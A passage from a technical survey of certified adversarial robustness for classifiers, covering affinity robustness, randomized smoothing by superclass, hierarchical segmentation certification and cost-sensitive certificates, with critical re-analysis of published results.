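Eight of the 22 misfits contain only vehicles, such as {bus, streetcar} and {bicycle, tractor, motorcycle}. They don't fit because CIFAR-100 splits vehicles between two superclasses. If one affinity set held all the vehicles, 40 of the 54 sets would fit. A more sensible grouping might therefore have gained more than 4.2 points, but nobody has trained a network with one.

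### Easier scoring or better training

Affinity VRA is more lenient than VRA, since a network that ranks leopard just above jaguar on a photograph of a jaguar can still get credit. Some of the gain must come from this leniency. Any remaining gain would come from training the network without requiring it to separate leopards from jaguars.

To separate the effect of scoring from that of training, one could measure the affinity VRA of the strictly trained network without retraining it. Any improvement over its ordinary VRA would be due to the scoring, and any further improvement in the affinity network would be due to training. The strict network already computes all the scores and bounds needed for this. Leino and Fredrikson do not report the result, but they offer some indirect evidence.

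They first observe that on CIFAR-100 the relaxed top-5 network certified a single class for 5% of the images that the strict network had rejected. They suggest that the looser objective helped the network learn robust boundaries in general. But 5% of the rejected images is only about 3% of the test set, and they don't say how many images had a single-class certificate from the strict network but not from the relaxed one. If about 80% of the images certified by the relaxed network had a stable one-class set, it certified a single class for roughly 35% of the test set, compared with 36% for the strict network. The relaxed network therefore seems to have lost about as many single-class certificates as it gained. On EuroSAT the same calculation gives a net loss, with 74% for the relaxed network and 80% for the strict one.

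Their stronger argument is about the superclasses. Of the images that the relaxed top-5 network certified, 22% had a set that didn't match a superclass. Leino and Fredrikson calculate that rejecting those images too would raise the network's rejection rate by 16%, from 56.2% to about 65%. The network trained with superclass sets rejected only 59.9%, about 6% more than the top-5 network's original rate. The 65% and 59.9% are meant to measure the same property, so the five-point difference would have to come from training. Checking superclasses on a network not trained for them would also gain nothing over the strict network, whose 64% rejection rate is slightly better.

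This depends on what counts as a mismatch. Suppose {shark} and {shark, sea} are both stable for a photograph. The definition of affinity robustness accepts the photograph because {shark} fits inside the fish superclass. A count based only on the largest stable set would call it a mismatch because {shark, sea} doesn't fit. The paper doesn't state which rule it used, but judging by its numbers, it probably used the largest set. If one fitting stable set were enough, only images without a stable one-class set could fail, and they make up about 20% of those certified. Nearly all of them would have to fail to reach 22%, but most of the larger sets in the printed sample fit inside a superclass.

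The training effect disappears in a rough recalculation. If 41% of the images without a stable one-class set fail, as in the sample, the relaxed network's rejection rate rises only to about 60%, the same as the affinity network's. The sample is small and contains only correctly classified images, so this estimate could easily be off by a point or two. But the 16% figure is probably too high, and the evidence that training with affinity sets helped is much weaker than it looks.

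Training changed which images received certificates. The affinity network certified 34% of the images on which the relaxed network's set matched no superclass. In one example it replaced {shark, sea} with {shark, ray}, and in another it reduced {tulip, sweet pepper, poppy} to {tulip}. Together with the rejection rates, the 34% figure implies that the affinity network also certified some images that the relaxed network had rejected, making up at least 2% of the test set, even though the affinity network's requirement is stricter. Part of this may be luck, since two separately trained networks will always disagree about some borderline images.

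The accuracy column also suggests that lenient scoring explains much of the gain. Without perturbation, the affinity networks beat the strict ones by 5.5 and 6.8 points on EuroSAT and by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100, with each network scored by its own measure. These differences are close to the gains in VRA. But lenient scoring could not lower the rejection rate, because rejection doesn't depend on the true label. Rejections fell by three to five points in the same comparisons, so the affinity networks do answer more often, with a weaker guarantee.

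On EuroSAT, the strict and relaxed top-3 networks used the two-part loss that explicitly discourages rejection, while both affinity networks used plain cross-entropy, so some of the difference between the top-3 and affinity networks may be due to the loss. All three CIFAR-100 networks used the same loss and schedule.

Leino and Fredrikson also asked whether relaxing the guarantee amounts to having fewer classes. They trained a CIFAR-100 network for relaxed top-10 robustness, and it reached a VRA of about 55%, close to the 58% of a strict network on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. They had expected the relaxed task to be slightly harder, because some images get only a one-class guarantee even under the relaxed rule, and on those the network has to be exactly right. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two datasets contain different objects. The paper doesn't include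 the natural comparison for affinity sets, which would be a strict network trained on the 20 superclass labels.

### Steering advisories for drones

The remaining experiment uses ACAS Xu, the drone system with five steering advisories from hard left to hard right. It bases its advice on the distance and direction of another aircraft, that aircraft's heading and the speed of both. Developers first stored the advice in a lookup table that needed more than two gigabytes of memory, according to *Reluplex* (2017), a paper about a solver for proving properties of neural networks. Forty-five small networks later replaced the table. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network to use.

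The original data are not public, so Leino and Fredrikson generated random inputs within the normal ranges and labelled them with a publicly available ACAS Xu network. They then trained a new network on these labels, with the four pairs of neighbouring advisories as affinity sets.

The network reached an affinity VRA of 74.9%, rejected 19.5% of the inputs and had an accuracy of 85.8%. Another 5.6% were certified but wrong. The labels came from another network, so "wrong" means disagreeing with that network, and none of these figures measures how well the advice prevents collisions.

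They estimated the shortest distance between two inputs with different labels at about 0.02 and used half of that, 0.01, as the radius. At this radius, the sampled inputs with different labels were far enough apart for strict local robustness. There are no results for a strict network, so the experiment shows that affinity robustness can be certified quickly on this task, but not that the relaxation gained anything. The 0.02 estimate also depends on how many random inputs they drew, because the labelling network switches abruptly from one advisory to the next and a larger sample would contain closer pairs on either side of a switch.

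### The comparison with DeepSafe

Leino and Fredrikson compared their network with DeepSafe, Gopinath and colleagues' method for finding regions of inputs in which a network never gives a particular wrong answer. DeepSafe first groups inputs with known labels into clusters, then keeps splitting any cluster with more than one label until every cluster has a single label. Each cluster then defines a ball whose radius is the average distance of the cluster's members from the centre.

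The Reluplex solver then tests each ball against one wrong label at a time, starting with the label ranked second at the ball's centre, because it is the most likely to produce a counterexample. In an early run on ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues gave the solver up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest clusters. It proved 18 of them safe against every wrong advisory and another nine safe against some. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) reported 177 safe regions, 125 of them safe against every wrong advisory and 52 against particular ones.

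Leino and Fredrikson contrast DeepSafe's average of 7.6 hours per certified point with their own single forward pass. They also describe their network's 19.5% rejection rate as comparable to the 16% of points on which DeepSafe ran out of time. But DeepSafe was not checking a fixed radius, so nobody knows what share of points it would have certified if it had been.

The two methods also worked on different networks and inputs. DeepSafe analysed an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden units, while Leino and Fredrikson trained one with 3,000. DeepSafe concentrated on dense clusters, where Gopinath and colleagues expected the network to behave consistently, whereas Leino and Fredrikson's 2021 experiment used random inputs that could fall anywhere in the input space.

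DeepSafe also proved more about each region. In an example from Păsăreanu and colleagues, the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the changes to the five inputs add up to no more than 0.28. That region contains an $L_2$ ball of radius 0.125, about twelve times the radius in the 2021 experiment if both scaled the inputs the same way. DeepSafe can also show an engineer any counterexample it finds. When a GloRo network rejects an input, the rejection doesn't show whether the input is unsafe or the bound was too loose.

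DeepSafe was also no longer the fastest alternative by 2021. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Leino and colleagues, 2021) described a checker for existing networks that ran several orders of magnitude faster than complete verifiers, the kind of solver DeepSafe relied on. Few methods could be faster than a single forward pass, but comparing its milliseconds with DeepSafe's hours exaggerates its advantage over the methods then available.

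Some of DeepSafe's counterexamples are relevant to whether affinity sets should consist of neighbouring advisories. Gopinath and colleagues found inputs for which the network advised a strong left turn instead of a strong right. These advisories are at opposite ends of the scale, so no affinity set contains both. ACAS Xu experts confirmed that the answers were wrong but considered them border cases of little importance. However, the affinity sets do permit a change from "left" to "clear of conflict", which could be serious if the other aircraft is close and the drone needs to turn. How much a wrong advisory matters depends on where the aircraft are, which a fixed list of pairs cannot take into account.

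Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted to use safe regions as one part of a larger proof. For example, if a car's network is proven to classify every input in some region as a red light, engineers can separately prove that the brakes stop the car whenever the network outputs red, and together the two proofs cover the whole system. An affinity certificate could replace the first proof, but it would make the second harder. If a drone's certified set is {left, clear of conflict}, the second proof has to show that the drone stays safe under either advisory, and also if an attacker keeps switching between them.

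### Later experiments

There is no known replication of the 2021 experiments or later use of affinity robustness. The most similar recent certified method uses conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of classes, chosen so that a stated share of the sets, such as 90%, contain the true class. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks with tightly controlled Lipschitz constants to calculate how far an attack could shift the scores, and builds sets that maintain the stated coverage under attack. The method produced smaller sets than earlier robust methods and took less time. It guarantees how often the set contains the true class but doesn't restrict which other classes appear, so {keyboard, snake} would be as acceptable as {oak, maple}.

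## Certifying a broader label with random noise

Lipschitz certificates require a network whose scores change slowly, which usually means training one for the purpose. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it derives a certificate from the classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input. Counting those votes by superclass instead of by fine class certifies the broader label.

### The vote and its radius

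Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard form of the guarantee. Start with any classifier $f$, and add to every pixel value a random number $\eta$ from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to the noisy input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P(f(x + \eta) = c).$$

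A small change to the input may flip the answer of $f$, but $g$ depends on a distribution of noisy points around the input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a small shift cannot change this distribution much. The noise is also far larger than the attack. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ typically has an $L_2$ norm of about 194, while the certified radii are mostly below 2.

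Suppose the winning class has a share $p$ of the votes and an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the points that $f$ assigns to the winning class from all others, and the attacker moves straight towards the far side. The share then falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve below $z$. The class is certain to win while its share stays above one half, which gives the radius

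$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If the runner-up's share $p_B$ is also known, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone.

Nobody can compute the shares exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates them. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winner, then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on the winner's share. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. The network also has to recognise noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues added noise during training.

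With that much computation, they certified 37% of a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures correctly at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for *LipNeXt*, whose certificates don't depend on sampling.

### Counting the votes by superclass

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives this as the reason smoothing applies to any classifier without modification. That includes a classifier that runs $f$ and looks up the superclass of its output, so the superclass certificate is an ordinary smoothing certificate and needs no new proof.

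Suppose a network labels noisy copies of a picture as car with probability 0.45, truck with 0.40 and road with 0.15, and let $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Vote | Winner's share | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| by fine class | car, 0.45 | none from the majority formula, 0.03 from the formula with the runner-up |
| by superclass | vehicle, 0.85 | 0.52 |

No fine class has a majority, but the vehicle label has a radius of about 0.52, which is half of $\Phi^{-1}(0.85) \approx 1.04$. Sampling error reduces this radius, and the reduction is larger when there are fewer copies. If 85% of 100,000 copies are classified as vehicles, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is 0.51. If 85 of 100 are, it is about 0.28.

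The certificate covers only a system that counts votes by superclass. At the edge of the 0.52 radius, road may have half the votes while car and truck have a quarter each, so a vote among fine classes would return "road". A fine-class vote is certain to return a vehicle only within about 0.30, because beyond that distance road could have more than a third of the votes and beat both car and truck.

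The sets may overlap. For any set $S$, checking whether the predicted class is in $S$ gives a binary classifier, and smoothing can certify a "yes". So $S$ could be one of the overlapping EuroSAT triples or the tolerable answers from one row of a cost matrix, as long as someone chooses it before counting the votes.

### A label for every pixel

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended the method to semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a picture. Its algorithm, SegCertify, sets a threshold $\tau$ and rejects every pixel whose top class cannot be shown to have more than that share of the votes. If it instead certified every pixel and reported the smallest radius, one unstable pixel could ruin the result for the whole picture. The remaining pixels all get the same radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is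 0.17 when $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$.

A second problem is the number of pixels, which is about 2.1 million in a street scene from Cityscapes. If every test had a 0.1% chance of error, one picture could contain about 2,000 false certificates. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of tests, leaving each pixel less than one chance in two billion of error. With 100 noisy copies, a label needs at least 98 votes for us to conclude, at that level, that its true share exceeds 75%.

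This is much stricter than the car and truck example suggests. A pixel with a true share of 0.85 for vehicle would almost certainly be rejected after 100 copies, and would need roughly 700 for an even chance of being accepted. Grouping classes therefore helps mainly where nearly all of the disagreement is between classes in the same group.

### How AdaptiveCertify chooses the level of detail

SegCertify rejects many pixels on which the network wavers between related classes. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues designed AdaptiveCertify, the algorithm in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, to give such pixels a broader label. It uses a tree of classes and works in four steps:

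1. Run the network on a first batch of 10 noisy copies and average the class probabilities at each pixel.
2. Measure the gap between the two most probable classes. A small gap moves the pixel to a coarser level of the tree. The candidate label is the group at that level that contains the most probable class.
3. Run the network on a second batch, usually of 100 copies. Replace each prediction with its group at the chosen level, and count the votes for the candidate.
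4. Test whether the candidate's true share exceeds $\tau$, with the Bonferroni correction. If the votes don't prove it, reject the pixel.

On Cityscapes, a pixel apparently keeps its fine class if the gap is above 0.25 and otherwise moves up one level. A pixel with average probabilities of 0.45 for car and 0.40 for truck has a gap of 0.05, so it would be tested as "vehicle".

The rule depends only on the size of the gap, not on which classes produce it. If car had 0.45, road 0.40 and truck 0.15, the pixel would still be tested as "vehicle", although road, the closest alternative to car, is not a vehicle. The test would then fail, and the broader label would not have helped. On the same noisy copies, however, AdaptiveCertify never rejects more pixels than SegCertify, because a group always gets at least as many votes as any class in it.

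The two batches have to be separate because the statistical test is valid only for a label chosen without looking at the votes used to test it. Suppose "car", "vehicle" and "dynamic obstacle" each have a 0.1% chance of passing by luck. Someone who counts the votes first and then reports whichever label passed could have a 0.3% chance of issuing a false certificate. With a fresh second batch, an unlucky first batch can lead to a poor choice of level, which can cause a needless rejection or an overly vague answer, but it doesn't make a false certificate more likely.

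### What an attacker can still change

The guarantee for a perturbed picture assumes that each pixel keeps the level chosen for the original picture. A deployed system that receives only the perturbed picture would draw a new first batch and choose the levels again. It might then answer "car" or "dynamic obstacle" instead of "vehicle".

The thresholded model might also reject the pixel. Fischer and colleagues' theorem, which AdaptiveCertify inherits, states that the thresholded model's output stays the same throughout the radius, but the proof establishes only that the same label keeps the most votes. In the vehicle example with a threshold of 0.75, the radius is 0.34, and a perturbation of that size could lower the vehicle share from 0.85 to 0.64. Vehicle would still win, but with too few votes to pass the threshold. Cohen and colleagues had described a similar weakness in their own prediction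 procedure. Inside the certified radius, an attacker may be able to cause frequent abstentions by pushing the winner's share down to just over one half.

However, the attacker cannot obtain a contradictory label, except through a small chance of sampling error. If the system certifies "vehicle" on the original picture, "vehicle" has more than half of the votes everywhere within the radius. Any label that passes the threshold on the perturbed picture, at any level of the tree, also has more than half of the votes there. Two labels with a majority must share some votes, and in a tree that happens only if one label contains the other. The answer can therefore become more specific, more general or missing, but it can't change from "vehicle" to "road".

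### Certified Information Gain

If every certified pixel counted equally, an algorithm could get a perfect score by calling everything "thing". Anani and colleagues therefore score their results with Certified Information Gain (CIG), which gives less credit to broader labels. A pixel with a correct certified label $v$ earns

$$1 - \frac{\log G(v)}{\log |\mathcal{Y}|},$$

where $G(v)$ is the number of fine classes under that label and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of fine classes in the dataset. Rejected pixels and wrong labels earn nothing, and the score of a picture is the average over its pixels.

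On Cityscapes, "human" covers two of the 19 classes, so a correct "human" label earns

$$1 - \frac{\log 2}{\log 19} \approx 0.76.$$

A correct "person" scores 1, and a label that covers all 19 classes scores 0. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* lists six of the evaluated classes under "vehicle": car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. If the tree uses the same six, a correct "vehicle" scores 0.39.

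Affinity VRA counts a correct set of five classes as much as a single correct class. CIG accounts for how many classes a label covers, but not for whether the distinction between those classes matters. A label that covered person and pole would get the same 0.76 as "human".

### Results on street scenes and everyday pictures

Anani and colleagues compared the two algorithms on four datasets. ACDC contains street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, while PASCAL-Context and COCO-Stuff contain varied scenes. The figures below are averages over the first 100 pictures of each dataset, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and a radius of 0.17.

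| Dataset | Classes | Rejected, SegCertify | Rejected, AdaptiveCertify | CIG, SegCertify | CIG, AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 7.3% | 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | 19 | 21.8% | 16.4% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| PASCAL-Context | 59 | 20.6% | 16.1% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 | 21.7% | 14.2% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

AdaptiveCertify rejected between a fifth and a third fewer pixels, but the information score rose by only 0.01 or 0.02. On COCO-Stuff, 7.5% of the pixels gained a certificate and the score rose by about 0.02, so each of these pixels received roughly a quarter of the full credit on average. Both algorithms certified similar shares of pixels at the finest level, so little of the shortfall can come from pixels that were given a broader label when a fine one could have been certified. Most of the new labels must have been either very broad or wrong.

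Rejections are most common along the edges of objects, where the label changes. On Cityscapes, SegCertify rejected 19.3% of the pixels near an edge and 5.1% of the others. AdaptiveCertify lowered these rates to 13.7% and 3.7%, a reduction of more than a quarter in each case. Gains varied by class. The share of certified toaster pixels in COCO-Stuff rose by 65 percentage points, far more than the average, while road pixels in ACDC gained nothing because road has no broader group in the tree.

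Anani and colleagues chose the thresholds that decide when a pixel moves to a coarser level by searching for the highest CIG. On Cityscapes, they tried more than 63 combinations. They ran the search on the first 100 test images of each dataset, apparently the same images used for the figures above. Because they picked the best of so many settings on the same images, a gain of 0.01 in the score is weak evidence of an improvement on new ones.

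The drop in rejections is more trustworthy. The rejection rate can't rise, whatever the thresholds, and it also falls on pictures that weren't used in the search. Over the first 200 pictures of COCO-Stuff, it fell from 20% to 13%. Subtracting the results for the first 100 gives a fall from about 18% to 12% on the second 100.

Stronger noise produced bigger differences but poor results overall. With $\sigma = 0.5$, double the noise used in training, the rejection rate on Cityscapes fell from 26% to 15%, and CIG rose from 0.41 to 0.44. At that noise level the network misclassifies much of the picture, and no grouping of classes can correct these errors.

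### The expense of sampling

SegCertify took about 93 seconds to process a full-size Cityscapes image with 100 noisy copies, compared with half a second for the network alone. AdaptiveCertify adds only a group lookup, so certifying a broader label takes hardly any longer than certifying a fine one.

Affinity robustness requires certifying a stable top-$k$ set. Leino and Fredrikson considered adapting the smoothing method of Jia and colleagues, which certifies one class at a time. A simple version would need on the order of $K^2$ runs, each with 100,000 noisy copies, to find a stable set of up to $K$ classes. They estimated that this would take about a minute per input on hardware like theirs. A better implementation could use the same noisy copies for all the checks and divide the permitted error among them, as SegCertify does for its pixels, which would bring the computation close to that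 of a single run.

Sampling is still slow, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this among the method's major drawbacks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* compared SegCertify with a Lipschitz certificate on pictures of pets, using the same network for both. At a radius of 0.1, SegCertify took about a minute per picture and reached a certified pixel accuracy of 83.1% with $\sigma = 0.2$ but only 53.5% with $\sigma = 0.3$. The Lipschitz certificate reached 81.8% in a tenth of a second. The Lipschitz test for set containment would run just as fast on each pixel's scores and could supply broader labels without sampling, but there is no known attempt to do this.

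AdaptiveCertify also has no known direct successor, though later work has extended pixelwise smoothing in other ways. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies it to maps showing which pixels influenced a prediction. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) changes the shape of the noise but evaluates segmentation by certified pixel accuracy and abstentions.

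Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. Their method, based on conformal prediction, left fewer than 0.08% of Cityscapes pixels uncertified at radii where AdaptiveCertify had rejected between 5% and 28%. Their certificates apply to the original network, whereas smoothing certifies only the vote. But they assume that the perturbation is drawn uniformly at random from the ball. An attacker does not choose at random and may look for exactly the few perturbations that such a guarantee leaves out.

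## Cost matrices and graded distances

Affinity sets divide mistakes into tolerable and intolerable ones. Cost matrices and graded distances allow finer distinctions. A cost matrix gives each kind of mistake its own number, so mistaking a melanoma for a mole can count as worse than the reverse. Graded distances keep the affinity sets but require the model to withstand larger input changes for some pairs of classes than for others.

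### From sets to a table of costs

A cost matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each answer. The entry $C_{jk}$ is the harm done when the model answers $k$ for an input of class $j$. This invented matrix covers two benign and two malignant skin lesions:

| True class | Mole | Seborrhoeic keratosis | Melanoma | Squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
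| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Melanoma | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If every 10 were a 1, the matrix would describe two disjoint affinity sets, one benign and one malignant, with zero cost for confusions within a set and equal cost for confusions between them. The 10s make the costs asymmetric because missing a cancer may be fatal, while sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor wastes an appointment. A cost matrix can also express degrees of harm within a group, which a set cannot.

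The correspondence does not hold when sets overlap. In ACAS Xu, the drone system, the pairs of neighbouring steering advisories ensure that no certified input can produce both "left" and "right". A matrix can give neighbours zero cost, but then both "left" and "right" have zero cost in the row for "clear of conflict", and a certificate based on that row would allow an input that can produce both. A matrix assigns a cost to each mistake separately, so it can't exclude a combination of mistakes that are tolerable one at a time.

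The larger difficulty is filling in the cost matrix. With $m$ classes there are $m(m-1)$ possible mistakes, each needing a cost, or 90 for CIFAR-10, 9,900 for CIFAR-100 and 999,000 for ImageNet. Sorting the same classes into disjoint groups takes one decision per class.

Cardiologists have built a matrix of realistic size, but to score programs, not to certify them. In *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs using heterogeneous labels*, Reyna, Sadr and colleagues describe a 2021 competition to diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms, with a score that reflects the risks of different misdiagnoses among 30 conditions. According to the organisers' announcement, *New Challenge scoring function*, a wrong diagnosis earns partial credit if the cardiologists judged that it leads to similar treatment or outcomes. The organisers also simplified the matrix by scoring some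 distinct diagnoses as if they were the same, in effect using small affinity sets. Nine of the 30 conditions fall into four such sets, which leaves 25 diagnoses to compare and reduces the number of possible mistakes from 870 to 600.

Even so, a participant pointed out that the weights could let random answers outscore a program that always reported a normal heartbeat, since a random answer sometimes names a condition similar to the true one. Matt, replying for the organisers, defended the principle that naming a similar abnormality is better than missing the abnormality entirely, but added, "We don't pretend that our weights are the 'correct' ones."

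### Where the idea came from

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) brought cost matrices into certified robustness. In the simplest version, each matrix entry is 0 or 1, with 1 marking a costly mistake. An image of class $j$ passes if a certificate shows that, under every permitted change to the image, the score for $j$ stays at least as high as the score for every class with a 1 in row $j$. The training loss is the ordinary classification loss, which still counts every error on unaltered images, plus a robustness penalty for the costly mistakes.

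One of their tasks on CIFAR-10 is a one-way version of an affinity grouping. Only changes from an animal to a vehicle matter, so 24 of the 90 off-diagonal entries in the cost matrix are 1. At an $L_\infty$ radius of 2/255, a network trained for strict robustness had no guarantee against such a change for 16.67% of the animal pictures. Training with the matrix lowered this to 7.42%, and the ordinary error rate also fell, from 31.80% to 26.65%.

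Zhang and Evans tried graded costs on handwritten digits, with a cheque forger in mind. Changing a digit $i$ to a larger digit $j$ cost $(i-j)^2$, so changing a 1 to a 9 cost 64 and to a 2 cost 1. Changing a digit to a smaller one cost nothing. They concede that there is no obvious cost matrix with a real security meaning for the toy datasets they used.

The measure for graded costs adds up the costs of all the wrong answers that the certificate fails to exclude, then averages over the images. But an attacker can cause only one of those answers at a time. An image with nine possible errors costing 1 each adds 9 to the total, while an image with one possible error costing 8 adds only 8, though its worst outcome is much worse. A worst-case measure would use each image's largest remaining cost instead of the sum.

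### Guarantees in one direction

The simplest one-way problem has two classes. A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no reason to make ordinary mail look like spam. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) therefore certifies robustness only for the sensitive class, such as spam or malware.

They use a network whose score $g$ is a convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards and never dips below any of its tangents. A positive score means spam. The tangent at the current input gives a lower limit on the score everywhere else, so the message must still count as spam at least until the tangent reaches zero. If $g$ takes the input directly, the certified radius is the score divided by the size of its slope:

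$$r(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_*}.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the change; for $L_2$ the two are the same. For example, if the input is a single number and $g(x) = x^2 - 1$, then at $x = 3$ the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the radius is about 1.33. The true distance to the boundary at $x = 1$ is 2, so the certificate is correct but conservative. A convex function has no matching upper bound, so this formula can certify only one class. To make the networks more expressive, Pfrommer and colleagues first pass the input through a simple fixed function and divide the radius by that function's Lipschitz constant.

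Adding a constant to every email's spam score enlarges the certified radii for spam but makes the filter label more ordinary mail as spam. If the constant is large enough, the filter labels everything as spam, so the radius is unlimited but all ordinary mail is misclassified. To compare methods fairly, the constant is therefore chosen so that the filter is equally accurate on both classes.

One-way robustness also requires less space between classes. Under strict local robustness, two certified inputs with different labels lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Under one-way robustness, a certified spam message only has to lie more than $\varepsilon$ from any message that the filter passes, because the passed message does not need to be certified.

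The drawback in deployment is that the filter gives no certificate when it answers "not spam", which is the answer an attacker wants. The certified share of known spam measures how well the filter resists attack overall, but it gives no guarantee about a particular message that got through.

Larger one-way matrices have a related problem, because the applicable row depends on the true class and a deployed system has only its own prediction. If it classifies a melanoma as a mole and then uses the mole row, it applies only the small costs of misclassifying moles. If those costs were zero, the image would pass automatically. Affinity sets avoid this problem because their check never uses the true class, although a certified answer may still be wrong.

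Designing a detector of adversarial inputs involves a similar choice about which error to rule out. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* guarantees that its detector rejects every attack within the radius, but the detector also rejects some clean inputs. An earlier approach guaranteed that every input it flagged was adversarial, but it could miss attacks. Which is preferable depends on whether false alarms or missed attacks do more harm.

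### Certified radii for costly errors

Zhang and Evans built on a certification method that works only for fairly small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied cost matrices to randomized smoothing in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of an input, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

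Let $p_k$ be the share of votes for class $k$, $p_A$ the share of the winner, and $\Omega_y$ the set of classes with a positive cost in the row of the true class $y$. The groupwise radius compares the winner with the strongest costly class:

$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\max_{k \in \Omega_y} p_k\right)\right].$$

Within this radius, the original winner keeps more votes than every costly class, so the vote can't return a costly answer. It may return a different harmless one. The pairwise radius does the same for a single costly class $j$:

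$$r_{\text{pair}}(j) = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j)\right].$$

If the vote gets the unperturbed input wrong, Xin and colleagues set every radius to zero.

Their theorem puts the radii in order. For a correctly classified input and any costly class $j$,

$$r_{\text{pair}}(j) \;\ge\; r_{\text{group}} \;\ge\; r_{\text{standard}}.$$

All three formulas start from the winner's share and subtract a term for a rival. The standard radius uses the strongest of all rivals, the groupwise radius uses the strongest costly rival, and the pairwise radius uses one chosen costly rival. The proof follows because shrinking the list of rivals cannot raise the highest share on it. The groupwise and standard radii are equal when every wrong class is costly, and the groupwise and pairwise radii are equal when only one is.

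The shares have to be estimated from samples, so the certifier works as follows:

1. Use a first batch of noisy copies to guess the winner.
2. Count the votes on a second, larger batch.
3. Compute the standard radius from a lower bound on the winner's share, allowing a total chance of error $\alpha$.
4. Compute a groupwise radius by spending half of $\alpha$ on the winner's lower bound and dividing the other half among upper bounds for the costly classes.
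5. Return the larger radius, or abstain if neither is positive.

The fourth step has to bound several shares at once, so it can give a smaller radius than the third, and the certifier therefore computes both. In a network trained on noisy images, with cats as the true class, the fourth step gave the smaller radius for 0.9% of images when one class was costly and for 22.1% when all nine other classes were.

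Taking the larger radius slightly weakens the guarantee. Xin and colleagues prove that each radius is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, but the larger of the two is wrong if either one is. Because these events overlap, the bounds imply a total error probability of at most $1.5\alpha$, or 0.15% when $\alpha$ is 0.1%. Using the more cautious lower bound from step 4 in step 3 as well would bring the total back to $\alpha$.

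### Three radii for one picture

Consider again the picture whose noisy copies receive the label car with probability 0.45, truck with 0.40 and road with 0.15, at a noise level of $\sigma = 0.5$. The true class is car, and only road is a costly answer. With exact probabilities, the groupwise radius is

$$0.25 \times \left[\Phi^{-1}(0.45) - \Phi^{-1}(0.15)\right] \approx 0.25 \times (-0.13 + 1.04) \approx 0.23.$$

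The standard radius is only 0.03 because truck is a close second to car. Ignoring truck makes the radius about seven times larger, and counting car and truck together as "vehicle" raises it to about 0.52.

The two guarantees apply to different smoothed classifiers. The groupwise radius applies to a classifier that counts the votes for each class separately and outputs "car", while the superclass radius applies to one that adds the votes for car and truck and outputs "vehicle".

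The groupwise radius is also smaller than necessary. Even in a separate vote, road can't win within a radius of about 0.30. The formula gives a smaller radius because it requires the original winner to stay ahead of road, although it would be enough for any harmless class to do so.

A developer who only needs to know that something is a vehicle is better off counting votes by superclass and taking the larger radius. If a later step needs to know whether it is a car or a truck, counting votes separately for each class is more useful, and the groupwise radius still guarantees that perturbations within it won't change the answer to "road".

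### Training against particular mistakes

The certificate works on any smoothed classifier, but Xin and colleagues also train networks to enlarge the radii that matter. Training can't optimise vote counts directly because they change in jumps, so their method, Margin-CS, estimates the radii from the network's average class probabilities on noisy images. It then penalises the network when a correctly classified image's estimated radius falls short of a target. The target is higher for images of sensitive classes, and more serious errors get more weight.

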